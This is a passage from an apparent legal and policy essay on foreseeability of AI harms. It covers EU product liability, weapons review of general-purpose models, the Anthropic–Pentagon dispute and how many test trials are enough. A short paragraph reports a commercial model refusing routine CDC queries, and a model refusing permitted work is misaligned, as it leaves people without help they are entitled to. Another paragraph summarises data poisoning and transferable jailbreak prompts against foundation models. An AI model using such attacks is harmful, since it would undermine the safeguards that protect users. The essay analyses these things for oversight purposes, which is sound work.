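| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
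| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for opaque AI. Under the recitals, a claimant would not have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The manufacturer can still rebut any presumption.

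The directive also extends the manufacturer's responsibility beyond the date of sale. The maker of an ordinary kettle can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. A software company cannot use that defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The directive does not itself oblige companies to provide updates, and according to the recitals, a company would not be liable when an owner fails to install one. A cloud provider can seldom rely on this exception, since it updates the system itself.

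If an update makes the assistant dangerous and someone gets hurt, the developer is responsible for the defect, however small the change was. Courts therefore have less need to decide whether an update was "material", which writers on weapons review disagree about.

### The development-risk defence

The development-risk defence depends more directly on foreseeability, because the manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. The recitals refer to the most advanced accessible knowledge, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice also required that the knowledge be accessible. The court's adviser had given the example of a Manchurian researcher whose findings appeared only in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European manufacturer might reasonably have missed.

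The article refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control, so a developer could argue that the release date is enough. But the recital mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a company running an online assistant must keep up with new discoveries.

States may keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. The state must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion. A government could perhaps exclude the defence for AI companions sold to children, but it could not introduce a new exclusion for every product.

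Most of the states that have published their choices are keeping the defence. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) listed nine: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some exclude particular sectors. Finland plans to continue without the defence.

### Does known unpredictability defeat the defence?

Developers often say that their models can behave unpredictably. A claimant could treat this as an admission that the developer knew about the defect, while the developer could reply that it knew only that some unidentified defect might exist.

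Courts reached different results in two older cases about infected blood. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, although for part of the period no test could identify which bags. The judge rejected the defence because the danger was known, even if nobody could find it in a particular bag. In 1999 an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV. That risk was also known, but the available test could not detect such a recent infection.

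Under the English reasoning, a developer that knows its assistant occasionally gives dangerous medical advice cannot defend itself by arguing that it could not predict which answer would be dangerous. This seems the better approach when the type of failure is well known. It is less convincing when the developer knows only that new technology can surprise people, because that was true of almost every product for which legislators created the defence.

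The recital on unexpected behaviour helps claimants, but courts have yet to interpret it and claimants cannot count on it. It covers how to judge whether a product is defective and does not mention the defence. It also appears in a passage about products that learn after release, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to a model whose training has finished.

### National laws

The directive works through national legislation, and many states are late. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken earlier steps, and five had made no known public progress.

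Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small software businesses. Austria had consulted on a draft, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

If a state is late in putting a directive into national law, an injured person normally cannot yet enforce it against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can, and the person may be able to sue the state for the delay.

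### A quadrupled dose

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose assistant in Germany in February 2027. A woman uses it to quadruple a soup recipe. Much later in the same conversation, she asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache. The assistant applies the multiplier from the recipe and gives her four times the correct dose. She follows its advice for two days and damages her liver. The company had tested thousands of questions about medicines, but nobody had seen a number from one task affect another in this way.

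The company might first argue that the assistant's answer was information, which is not a product under the recitals. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The woman would reply that the newspaper printed bad advice, whereas the assistant's software processed her request wrongly. Her argument seems stronger, because the recitals distinguish the content of files from software that causes damage when it runs. But if she loses on this point, her claim under the directive fails.

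Her use was easy to foresee, since people often ask assistants about medicines. She would show the court the conversation and argue that the quadrupled dose was an obvious malfunction. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of one. She could also argue, if the judge thought this error less obvious, that proving a defect inside a large model was excessively difficult, and she would then need to show only that a defect was likely. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes would not be enough to make a defective product safe.

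Liver damage is typical of a paracetamol overdose, so the court could presume that the defect caused it. The company might rebut that presumption by showing that she took more than the assistant recommended. It could also point out that she ignored the maximum dose on the packet. If the court considered that careless, it could reduce or even refuse her compensation.

The company would need the development-risk defence only at that point. The company would describe the defect narrowly, as a recipe multiplier leaking into medical advice, and prove that no researcher had reported anything similar. The claimant would describe it more broadly, as dangerous dosing advice, which everyone in the industry knew could happen.

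She could add that engineers might have found even the narrow defect by having the same conversation with the model. If the error occurs once in ten million conversations, a million test conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, and the company would call it undiscoverable. But the directive's test is whether existing knowledge made the defect possible to discover, with no mention of cost or luck, which favours the woman. Some judges may still think practical limits matter, as the Amsterdam case suggests.

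A later victim would have an easier case. If users have 50 million conversations a day, the error will occur about five times daily. If the company keeps running the assistant after someone reports the error, it cannot easily argue that the defect is undiscoverable. The defence therefore leaves the first people hurt with the least protection. In Finland, the company could not use this defence against the woman.

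### Cost and politics

Businesses object that the new rules will be expensive. In January 2026 the Bundesrat (2026), the German parliament's chamber for state governments, pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers. The industry federation BDI said in Germany's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, 2026) that the changes tilted a balanced system against industry and risked abusive lawsuits. *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), predicts more litigation and notes that liability has no cap.

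These forecasts concern rules that courts have not yet applied. European manufacturers have been subject to strict product liability for decades, although the earlier rules required them to disclose less and claimants to prove more. The Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits, and on the availability of insurance, by December 2030.

Politicians disagree about whether the directive goes far enough. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development, while the Swedish centre-right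 member Arba Kokalari thought the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Van Sparrentak's idea would address a gap in protection for businesses. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Jahangir for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that several members thought European businesses were not fully protected when AI companies' experiments caused harm. Businesses cannot claim compensation under the product directive.

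### Harm that nobody can prevent

Another objection is that strict liability cannot encourage precautions that do not exist. If no test or design change would have prevented the overdose, making the company pay will not make the assistant safer.

Strict liability can still affect whether a company releases a product, and how widely. Suppose a new feature would earn its developer $30 million and cause $50 million in harm that no known precaution could prevent. A careful developer would release it under negligence and leave others with the losses, but under strict liability it would wait or pay for research into a solution. Withholding the feature is a good result if the developer's profit is the only benefit. But if the feature would also bring other people $60 million in benefits, withholding it would leave society $40 million worse off.

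Ramakrishnan worries about benefits that developers cannot capture, and *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* similarly says that lawmakers should take AI's gains into account when they set strict liability standards. A subsidy or a public contribution to a compensation fund could address the problem without leaving injured people to bear losses for everyone else's benefit. *Unsettled Law* (2024) raises the possibility of keeping negligence for developers that meet minimum safety standards and applying strict liability to the rest. This would encourage compliance, but it would not help someone hurt by an unforeseeable failure in a compliant system.

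### Small and open developers

A large company can insure itself more easily than a three-person firm. The directive helps small software makers somewhat by letting a manufacturer that builds their software into its own product agree by contract not to recover compensation from them. The injured person can still sue the small firm, and neither a contract nor national law may cap what the firm owes that person.

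Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside commercial activity. Under the recitals, supplying software for a price, or in most cases for personal data, counts as commercial. If a company later builds exempt software into a commercial product, that company is liable for the defects, not the volunteer who wrote the code.

The exemption is less clear for a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. Januschewsky, writing about free software tools in general, suspects that the business context would matter more than the fact that the tools are free. If that is right, the company could be liable for a model that strangers run on their own computers. It could publish a safer version but not make them install it, although the recitals would excuse it from liability for updates they ignored. Someone who substantially modifies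 the model and then offers it commercially also becomes a manufacturer, but this protects the original company only if it can prove that the defect was not already in the model it released.

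## What counts as normal use of a general-purpose system

All four views about foreseeability depend on some idea of normal use. Normal use is easy to identify for an artillery shell, because crews can do little with it except fire it. But a language model can draft letters and rank bombing targets without any change to the software, so anyone who has to foresee its effects must first decide which uses to consider. Even before that, an army may not know whether the model needs a legal review.

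### Software as a means of warfare

Article 36 applies to a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the Protocol does not define those terms. Klonowska, a researcher with the Asser Institute's DILEMA project on military AI, writes that the drafters deliberately left them undefined so that states could not escape review by inventing a new kind of tool. National definitions of a weapon mostly cover things that cause harm directly. Software that recommends a target causes harm only when someone acts on its recommendation, so the question is usually whether it counts as a means of warfare.

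Under an older, narrower reading, "means and methods" simply describes weapons. The means is the weapon's design, and the method is the way forces expect to use it. In 2003, the British Army lawyer McClelland read the words separately, so that a means of warfare could be equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" it belongs to. On his reading, a vehicle that clears mines needs a review.

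States have not settled what counts as a means of warfare apart from weapons, a question the Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 was "up for debate". But practice has moved towards the wider reading, partly because of cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual* says states should review cyber means of warfare. According to Klonowska, many have followed it, even though malicious code looks nothing like a traditional weapon and may do its damage through a long chain of events. Klonowska would exclude cyber espionage that only collects information.

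The word "direct" in McClelland's test is difficult to apply. An army needs diesel to attack, but no lawyer proposes reviewing diesel. Klonowska suggests asking whether an item could lead to breaches of international law, is integral to military decisions, turns information into something commanders can act on, and is intended for use in hostilities. A drone's video feed only displays information, but software that picks out vehicles in the feed and labels them as hostile would need a review if commanders relied on it to choose targets.

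Klonowska's question about breaches of the law is slightly circular, since answering it properly would take a legal review, but it works well enough for quick screening. The question about intended use is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its buyers and later users may intend different things.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known test cases are Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli decision-support systems. According to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. The magazine reported in April 2024 that officers relied on Lavender despite knowing it was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

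If the reporting is accurate, both systems easily pass McClelland's test, because they let a force find and attack far more targets than its analysts could find unaided. Lavender might qualify even as the military describes it. According to SIPRI, a surveillance system can need a review if it processes information used in targeting. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, so these arguments concern how a state bound by Article 36 should treat such software.

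Someone who prefers the narrow reading could reply that the law already covers every strike, because reviewers have approved the missile and the officer who orders the attack must obey IHL. If advice needs its own review, it is hard to say why maps, telephones and spreadsheets do not. The American practice of reviewing only weapons and weapon systems is close to this position.

A review that stops at the missile may overlook the larger source of error. Suppose a missile goes astray once in fifty shots, and the software names the wrong person once in ten. If the officers who approve strikes catch none of the software's mistakes, then in 1,000 strikes about 20 missiles will miss and about 100 will be aimed at the wrong person. A review of the missile examines only the 20 misses. Officers will catch some of the software's mistakes, but people tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily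 (automation bias). For software built to choose targets, the wider reading seems clearly better.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker point out in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that neither Lavender nor Gospel is a foundation model, their term for a general-purpose one. Each had a known function, so a reviewer would at least know what to examine. With a general-purpose model, McClelland's test can give different results for an army's transport office and its targeting team, even though both use identical software. The army has to know how its staff use the model before it can tell whether Article 36 applies.

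### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses a civilian version of this problem. It does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not settle the question for weapons. Its definitions are still useful because they separate three things that are often grouped together as "normal use".

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. Evidence of that intention includes instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements. A company therefore cannot advertise a chatbot to recruiters and then rely on a line in the manual that excludes recruitment.

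The EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must assess the risks of this misuse as well as those of intended use. The Act therefore requires more foresight about misuse than Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does.

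These two definitions work best when a provider has a particular purpose in mind. If a company sells an assistant for almost any task, hardly any use falls outside its purpose, and a list of every foreseeable use would be endless. The Act partly addresses this problem by moving responsibility to whoever narrows the purpose. If an employer sets up a general assistant to rank job applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The original company must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

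For the most capable models, the Act instead focuses on systemic risk. This is a risk specific to such models' high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, through either the models' reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The effects must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The model's developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks.

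The Act therefore uses "reasonably foreseeable" to describe what people will do with a system in its definition of misuse, but what may follow from a model's abilities, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose, in its definition of systemic risk. A developer who cannot list all the uses of a model may still know that it can find weaknesses in software, and can ask what would happen if many people had that ability. The European Commission's November 2025 proposals for amending the Act were mainly about delaying and simplifying duties, and did not rewrite these three definitions.

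### Reviewing the application or the model

The Act's combination of rules is a compromise between people who would regulate each application and people who think the model itself needs attention. In 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that the rules should focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model. A developer that had to manage the risks of every possible use would spend most of its effort on uses that never happened.

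In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about armed forces. Militaries use AI to process intelligence, nominate targets, steer weapons, plan supplies and handle paperwork, and an objection to one of these systems may not apply to another. Facial recognition raises questions about the source and quality of the photographs that are mostly irrelevant to software that schedules lorry repairs. Wood and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to name the particular system they mean and avoid the word "AI" as far as possible. They add that knowing which system is involved is rarely enough to judge whether its use is permissible, because context and limits on use usually matter more.

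This approach suits Article 36 because a reviewer needs a definite use to decide what to test. It is harder to apply in practice because one application may contain several models. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that combines satellite, radar and social media data. Some of its models recognise objects in images and others analyse text, while an interface lets users ask questions in plain English. A reviewer who examines only the finished product may not know where an error began.

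Khlaaf and colleagues argue that important risks arise in the underlying model and carry over to any system built on it. Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, where an attacker can plant harmful examples. Attackers can also find prompts that defeat a model's restrictions, and some of these prompts work on several models. The training data often contains personal information, which could help an enemy identify people to target. Adapting the model for military use does not reliably remove any of these weaknesses, and the army usually cannot trace all the data and human labour that went into the model. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that militaries may need to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models.

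The paper's evidence comes mostly from research demonstrations of attacks. It does not trace any battlefield error to a commercial foundation model, and tests on a sample of models could not establish its claim that attackers can always find methods that work on all existing models. The paper also says that a model built solely for the military would still make mistakes, so separating military models from commercial ones would solve only some of the problems. But an inherited weakness can matter without being universal, because if one popular model has it, many applications will too.

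Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 requests, whatever the task, and twenty offices have each built an application on the same model. If each office runs 1,000 tests separately, each has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, so on average two offices will find it. If they pool the same 20,000 tests, they have about an 86% chance of finding it, and then all twenty will know. Pooling is worse for a fault that only one office's task brings out, because the other offices' tests would not detect it.

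Wood and colleagues quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of AI with electricity, a technology with many applications. The comparison supports reviewing both the general-purpose model and each use of it. Governments require power companies to keep the voltage within limits and manufacturers to sell safe kettles. Neither requirement replaces the other, since a badly wired kettle can electrocute someone even when the supply is steady. For military AI, reviewers could share an examination of the model for faults that its applications might inherit, while each legal review concentrated on one use. The legal review would remain essential, because nobody can judge distinction or proportionality without knowing what the software is for.

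### From supply reports to targets

A practical weakness of application-by-application review is that somebody must notice when a new application begins. For example, an army whose state is a party to the Protocol might buy a language model to summarise logistics reports. Over the next six months, its staff might find other uses for the model without any change to the software.

| Month | What staff do with the model | Is this normal use? | Who knows? | Is a review due? |
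|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Summarise the army's own reports on fuel and spare parts | Yes | The buyers, the users and the supplier | Probably not |
| March | Summarise captured enemy supply reports for intelligence officers | Probably, since staff still use it to summarise | The intelligence section | Disputed |
| May | One officer asks which enemy fuel depots to strike first | No, because the army's instructions forbid it | That officer | Not for a single forbidden request, but a commander who learns of it should act |
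| July | The targeting team requests a ranked list every morning | Yes, whatever the instructions say | The team and its commander | Yes, before the practice begins |

A lawyer who took the narrow reading of "means of warfare" would see no need for a review in either March or July. On the wider reading, much depends on how the March summaries are used. If intelligence officers file them as background, their effect on the army's offensive capability is remote. If the officers use them to find depots to bomb, Klonowska's criteria point towards a review, even though the model has not suggested any targets.

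The usual rules about modified weapons would not cover the July case, because nobody has changed the software. The better argument for review relies on the text of Article 36, which covers the "adoption" of a new means of warfare as well as its acquisition. The army acquired the software as an office tool in January but did not adopt it as a means of warfare until July. If software stopped being new once it was bought for any purpose, a state could avoid review by first buying it for the supply department.

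No treaty sets how many times a misuse must be repeated before it counts as normal use. A sensible test would be whether commanders let a practice continue when they know about it, or would know if they checked the system's logs. This fits the ICRC's insistence that reviews consider how forces are likely to use a weapon. Under this test, a practice could also count as normal use even if commanders had deliberately avoided learning about it.

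Suppose the developer tuned the model on the army's own reports, in which every fuel store belonged to the army. One of the captured reports mentions a store that supplies a civilian hospital. The model puts it on the July list as a military depot, and the army bombs it. A reviewer in January would have had little reason to test for this mistake, because summarizing the army's own fuel stocks does not require telling military stores from civilian ones, but it would be among the first things for a reviewer in July to check. Whether the hospital's loss was foreseeable depends on which month's use counts as normal.

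A review of the model before purchase might have found poisoned training data, but probably not this error. Review by application would have had a good chance of finding it if someone had asked for a review in time. Anybody who gives staff a general-purpose model and an empty text box can foresee that they will try it on other tasks. In January, the army could easily have improved the chance of finding the error by limiting the tool to approved types of report, checking the logs each month, and requiring a lawyer's agreement before anyone used its output in targeting.

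The supplier may have known nothing after January. Its contract could have forbidden targeting or allowed every lawful use, and either clause might seem to define normal use. In 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers fought over that choice.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. The undisputed facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove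 all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic wanted the limits partly because it believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

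On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to two court cases.

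Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also held that the statute before her was directed at covert sabotage, not at open disagreement about contract terms. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

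On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The statute in that case is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, said the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

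Both decisions were in force in the autumn because they concern separate designations. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) that the appeal ruling could be used to coerce suppliers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request.

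### Can a contract fix normal use?

The judges were deciding questions of procurement law and constitutional rights, and neither court had to define the normal use of Claude. Their findings still show how little a usage policy controls. Judge Lin found that the policy for military work was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically, could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

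A supplier's usage policy forbids certain uses but does not prevent them, so a weapons reviewer could not treat it as a technical limit, like a speed limiter on an armed vehicle. If the department trains its staff to follow the policy and checks that they do, the reviewer can reasonably exclude the forbidden uses. If officers routinely ignore it, the forbidden uses count as normal in the review, and the supplier's remedy is a claim for breach of contract.

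Developers can also build their idea of proper use into a model through training. The appeals court's majority emphasised this, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners made arrangements suited to the agency's work. A question about a dangerous infection may be routine at the CDC but alarming from an anonymous customer, so a developer who applies one standard to all users will misjudge what is normal for some of them.

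The policy is more useful to a reviewer as a warning. Unlike the manufacturers' documents that McClelland distrusted, it drew attention to a weakness, and Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million by insisting on the policy. That makes the warning more credible, although Anthropic's values also influenced its position and a reviewer would still need tests. A military that used the model for autonomous attacks despite the warning could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen the model's mistakes.

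The same history would make it difficult for Anthropic to claim that it had not foreseen the forbidden use. A developer that forbids a use has thought of it, and if a customer has spent months demanding permission for that use, the developer knows that the customer may want to go ahead with it. In a product liability claim, the prohibition would help to show what the developer intended, but the forbidden use might still be foreseeable. In civilian cases under the AI Act, a clear prohibition can spare the original provider from handing over documentation to someone who turns its system into a high-risk one, but it does not make the misuse unforeseeable.

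The buyer's clause is even less informative about normal use. A weapons review determines which uses of a system are lawful, so a contract that permits "all lawful uses" presupposes the result of the review. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar words into every contract under which the department buys AI services. The same permission would then cover a model that schedules dental appointments and one that nominates targets, and a reviewer could not distinguish the two by reading their contracts.

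Under such a clause, the reviewer cannot rely on a contractual ban to exclude autonomous attack from the uses to examine, and must ask commanders what they plan to do. The clause also does not establish that the model is competent for every lawful use. An attack on a fuel depot can be lawful, but a model that cannot tell military depots from a hospital's fuel supply is unfit to choose the depot.

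Hegseth had a reasonable point about authority, because commanders answer for attacks under IHL and a company that cannot see the battlefield is badly placed to approve each operation. Anthropic itself accepted that military decisions belong to the department. But a state that insists on deciding for itself needs its own record of what each unit uses the model for, separate from the supplier's list of permitted uses. Somebody has to update that record when uses change, for example when logistics staff start asking the model about targets.

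## Whether testing can show a system's effects in advance

When an army records what each unit uses a model for, its reviewers know which uses to test. They must still decide how many trials are enough and how far the results apply to conditions outside the trials. Engineers have good methods for deciding both for ordinary equipment. The same methods work for AI, but they can require far more trials, and the results are less likely to hold in new conditions.

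### What a clean record proves

Suppose a target-recognition system labels 300 vehicles and gets all of them right. The testers may have been lucky, so the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the system fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, then:

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)^n

When a system passes n trials without a failure, statisticians calculate the failure rate at which that record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. They call this rate the 95% upper bound, and it is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the system fails at most 1% of the time, while a claim of 0.01% needs 30,000. If the system fails one of the 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the testers would need roughly 475 trials in all, with no second failure, to support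 the 1% claim.

This arithmetic applies to any system, military or civilian, but the number of tests needed depends on what else the testers know. The reviewer of the guided shell could calculate a one-in-65,536 miss without firing that many shells, because the misses followed a known curve. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so there are no small misses from which to estimate the chance of a large one. Many classifiers also produce confidence scores, which testers can sometimes use in a similar way. But these scores tend to become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, where a reviewer most needs them.

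The trials also have to be independent. A camera can record 300 frames of one tank in ten seconds, but labeling every frame correctly is much closer to passing one trial than to passing 300.

### Combinations of conditions

A failure rate measured on clear days may not hold at night. Suppose ten yes-or-no conditions might affect the system, such as darkness, rain, smoke, snow and whether the vehicle is moving. They give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Supporting the 1% claim separately for each combination would require 300 clean trials per combination, or 307,200 in total. At ten minutes each, physical trials would take nearly six years of continuous work. A simulator could run them much faster, but its results would be reliable only if it simulated conditions such as smoke and snow accurately.

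Testers can save effort if they know that failures depend on only one or two conditions at a time. Six well-chosen combinations of the ten conditions cover every possible setting of every pair. With 300 trials of each combination, the total falls to 1,800. But any three conditions have eight possible settings, so six combinations cannot cover them all. If the system fails only when it is dark and smoky and the vehicle is half hidden, the testers could easily miss the failure.

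Opacity makes testing harder mainly because testers cannot tell which combinations of conditions they can safely skip. An engineer who understands a mechanism can explain why darkness and snow do not interact, and can leave out the trials that combine them. If nobody can explain how a network reaches its labels, testers who leave out those trials are guessing. Brittleness makes the guess riskier, because a brittle system may work in two conditions and fail in a third that seems to a person to lie between them.

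A tester could instead draw 300 trials at random from real use. That supports the 1% claim for average use, but the average can hide a serious fault. If the 1,024 combinations are equally common and the system always fails in one of them, 300 random trials have about a 75% chance of missing that combination. A commander about to use the system in that combination could not foresee the failure from the average result.

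### Uses that nobody tested

Testers can draw random trials from real use only if they know what real use will be. A vehicle-recognition system has one task, so testers can at least list the conditions that might affect it. Buyers of a general-purpose model will give it tasks that nobody had thought of when testing began. This is an especially difficult form of distribution shift, because the task can change as well as the surroundings.

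Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time on the uses its developer tested. Another 2% of real use is of an untested kind, on which the model fails 5% of the time. The true failure rate is then:

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%

The overall failure rate is about twice the measured rate, and the small share of untested uses causes half of the failures. More trials of the listed uses would not reveal the problem. Even if the developer eliminated every failure on those uses, the overall rate would still be 0.1%. If untested uses later grew to 10% of the total, the overall rate would rise to about 0.6% without any change to the model.

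The developer cannot do this calculation before release, because it knows neither the 2% nor the 5%. After release, it can learn the first figure from its logs, if it has them, and the second by testing the new uses once it has noticed them. An army whose staff move a model from supply reports to lists of targets has the same problem, although its commanders have much more control over their staff than a company has over its customers.

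### Rare failures in large numbers

Testing can miss a rare failure that is almost certain to occur once software is widely used. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a developer who runs a million independent tests has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million, with 95% confidence, would take about three million tests without a failure. Yet if people use the software a billion times, a failure at that rate will occur about 1,000 times, and usually between about 940 and 1,060 times if the uses are independent.

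The developer can therefore foresee the number of failures fairly accurately without being able to foresee any particular one. In *Bolton v Stone*, a ball left the cricket ground about once every five years. A company that owned 10,000 such grounds should expect about 2,000 balls a year to leave them. A court or reviewer may therefore treat an effect as foreseeable when considering the whole service but not when considering a single use.

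The total is harder to predict when the uses are not independent, as is often the case when they share a model. A news story might lead thousands of people to ask the same unusual question on one day, and every copy of the model may make the same mistake.

This reasoning also applies to military software that staff use constantly, such as a tool for sorting intelligence, but it applies less well to weapons. If a weapon fails on average once in 10,000 uses and an army uses it 2,000 times in a war, the chance of at least one failure is 18%. The army would most likely see no failures, and one terrible accident would not show that the reviewer's estimate had been wrong.

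### One right answer or sixteen

Developers usually report how often a model gets a question right on one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The Google team wrote questions that people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one leading model had got it wrong and at least three of four people had got it right. They grouped each question with three close variants, for a total of 136 families and 544 questions.

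Eighteen models answered every question six times. A stricter measure, calculated from the results, was the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, or sixteen times in a row. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on sixteen.

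The results also show why it matters whether a model's mistakes are independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one attempt. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have answered the same question correctly sixteen times in a row about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A tester learns little by repeating a question that such a model has already answered correctly, and more by changing the question slightly.

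One family of four spatial reasoning questions shows how much a slight change can matter. The 18 models failed one variant in 78 of 108 attempts (72%), and 15 of them got it wrong at least once. They failed the other three in only 11 of 324 attempts (about 3%), so a tester who used only those three would have missed the high failure rate on the fourth.

A tester's own sense of difficulty is little help in finding such questions. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do best on the categories people found hardest, and vice versa. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with those than with text.

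Each question was included only if at least one model failed it, so these failure rates are higher than a typical user would see, and 14% is not a reliable estimate of how often a good model would fail in an army's office. This selection matters less for predicting performance in battle, since an enemy also looks for whatever makes the model fail. The finding about vision is a good reason to test any general-purpose model that will interpret drone pictures. It does not carry over directly to specialised target-recognition networks, because the study did not include them and most of its test pictures were AI-generated.

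### Agents in teams

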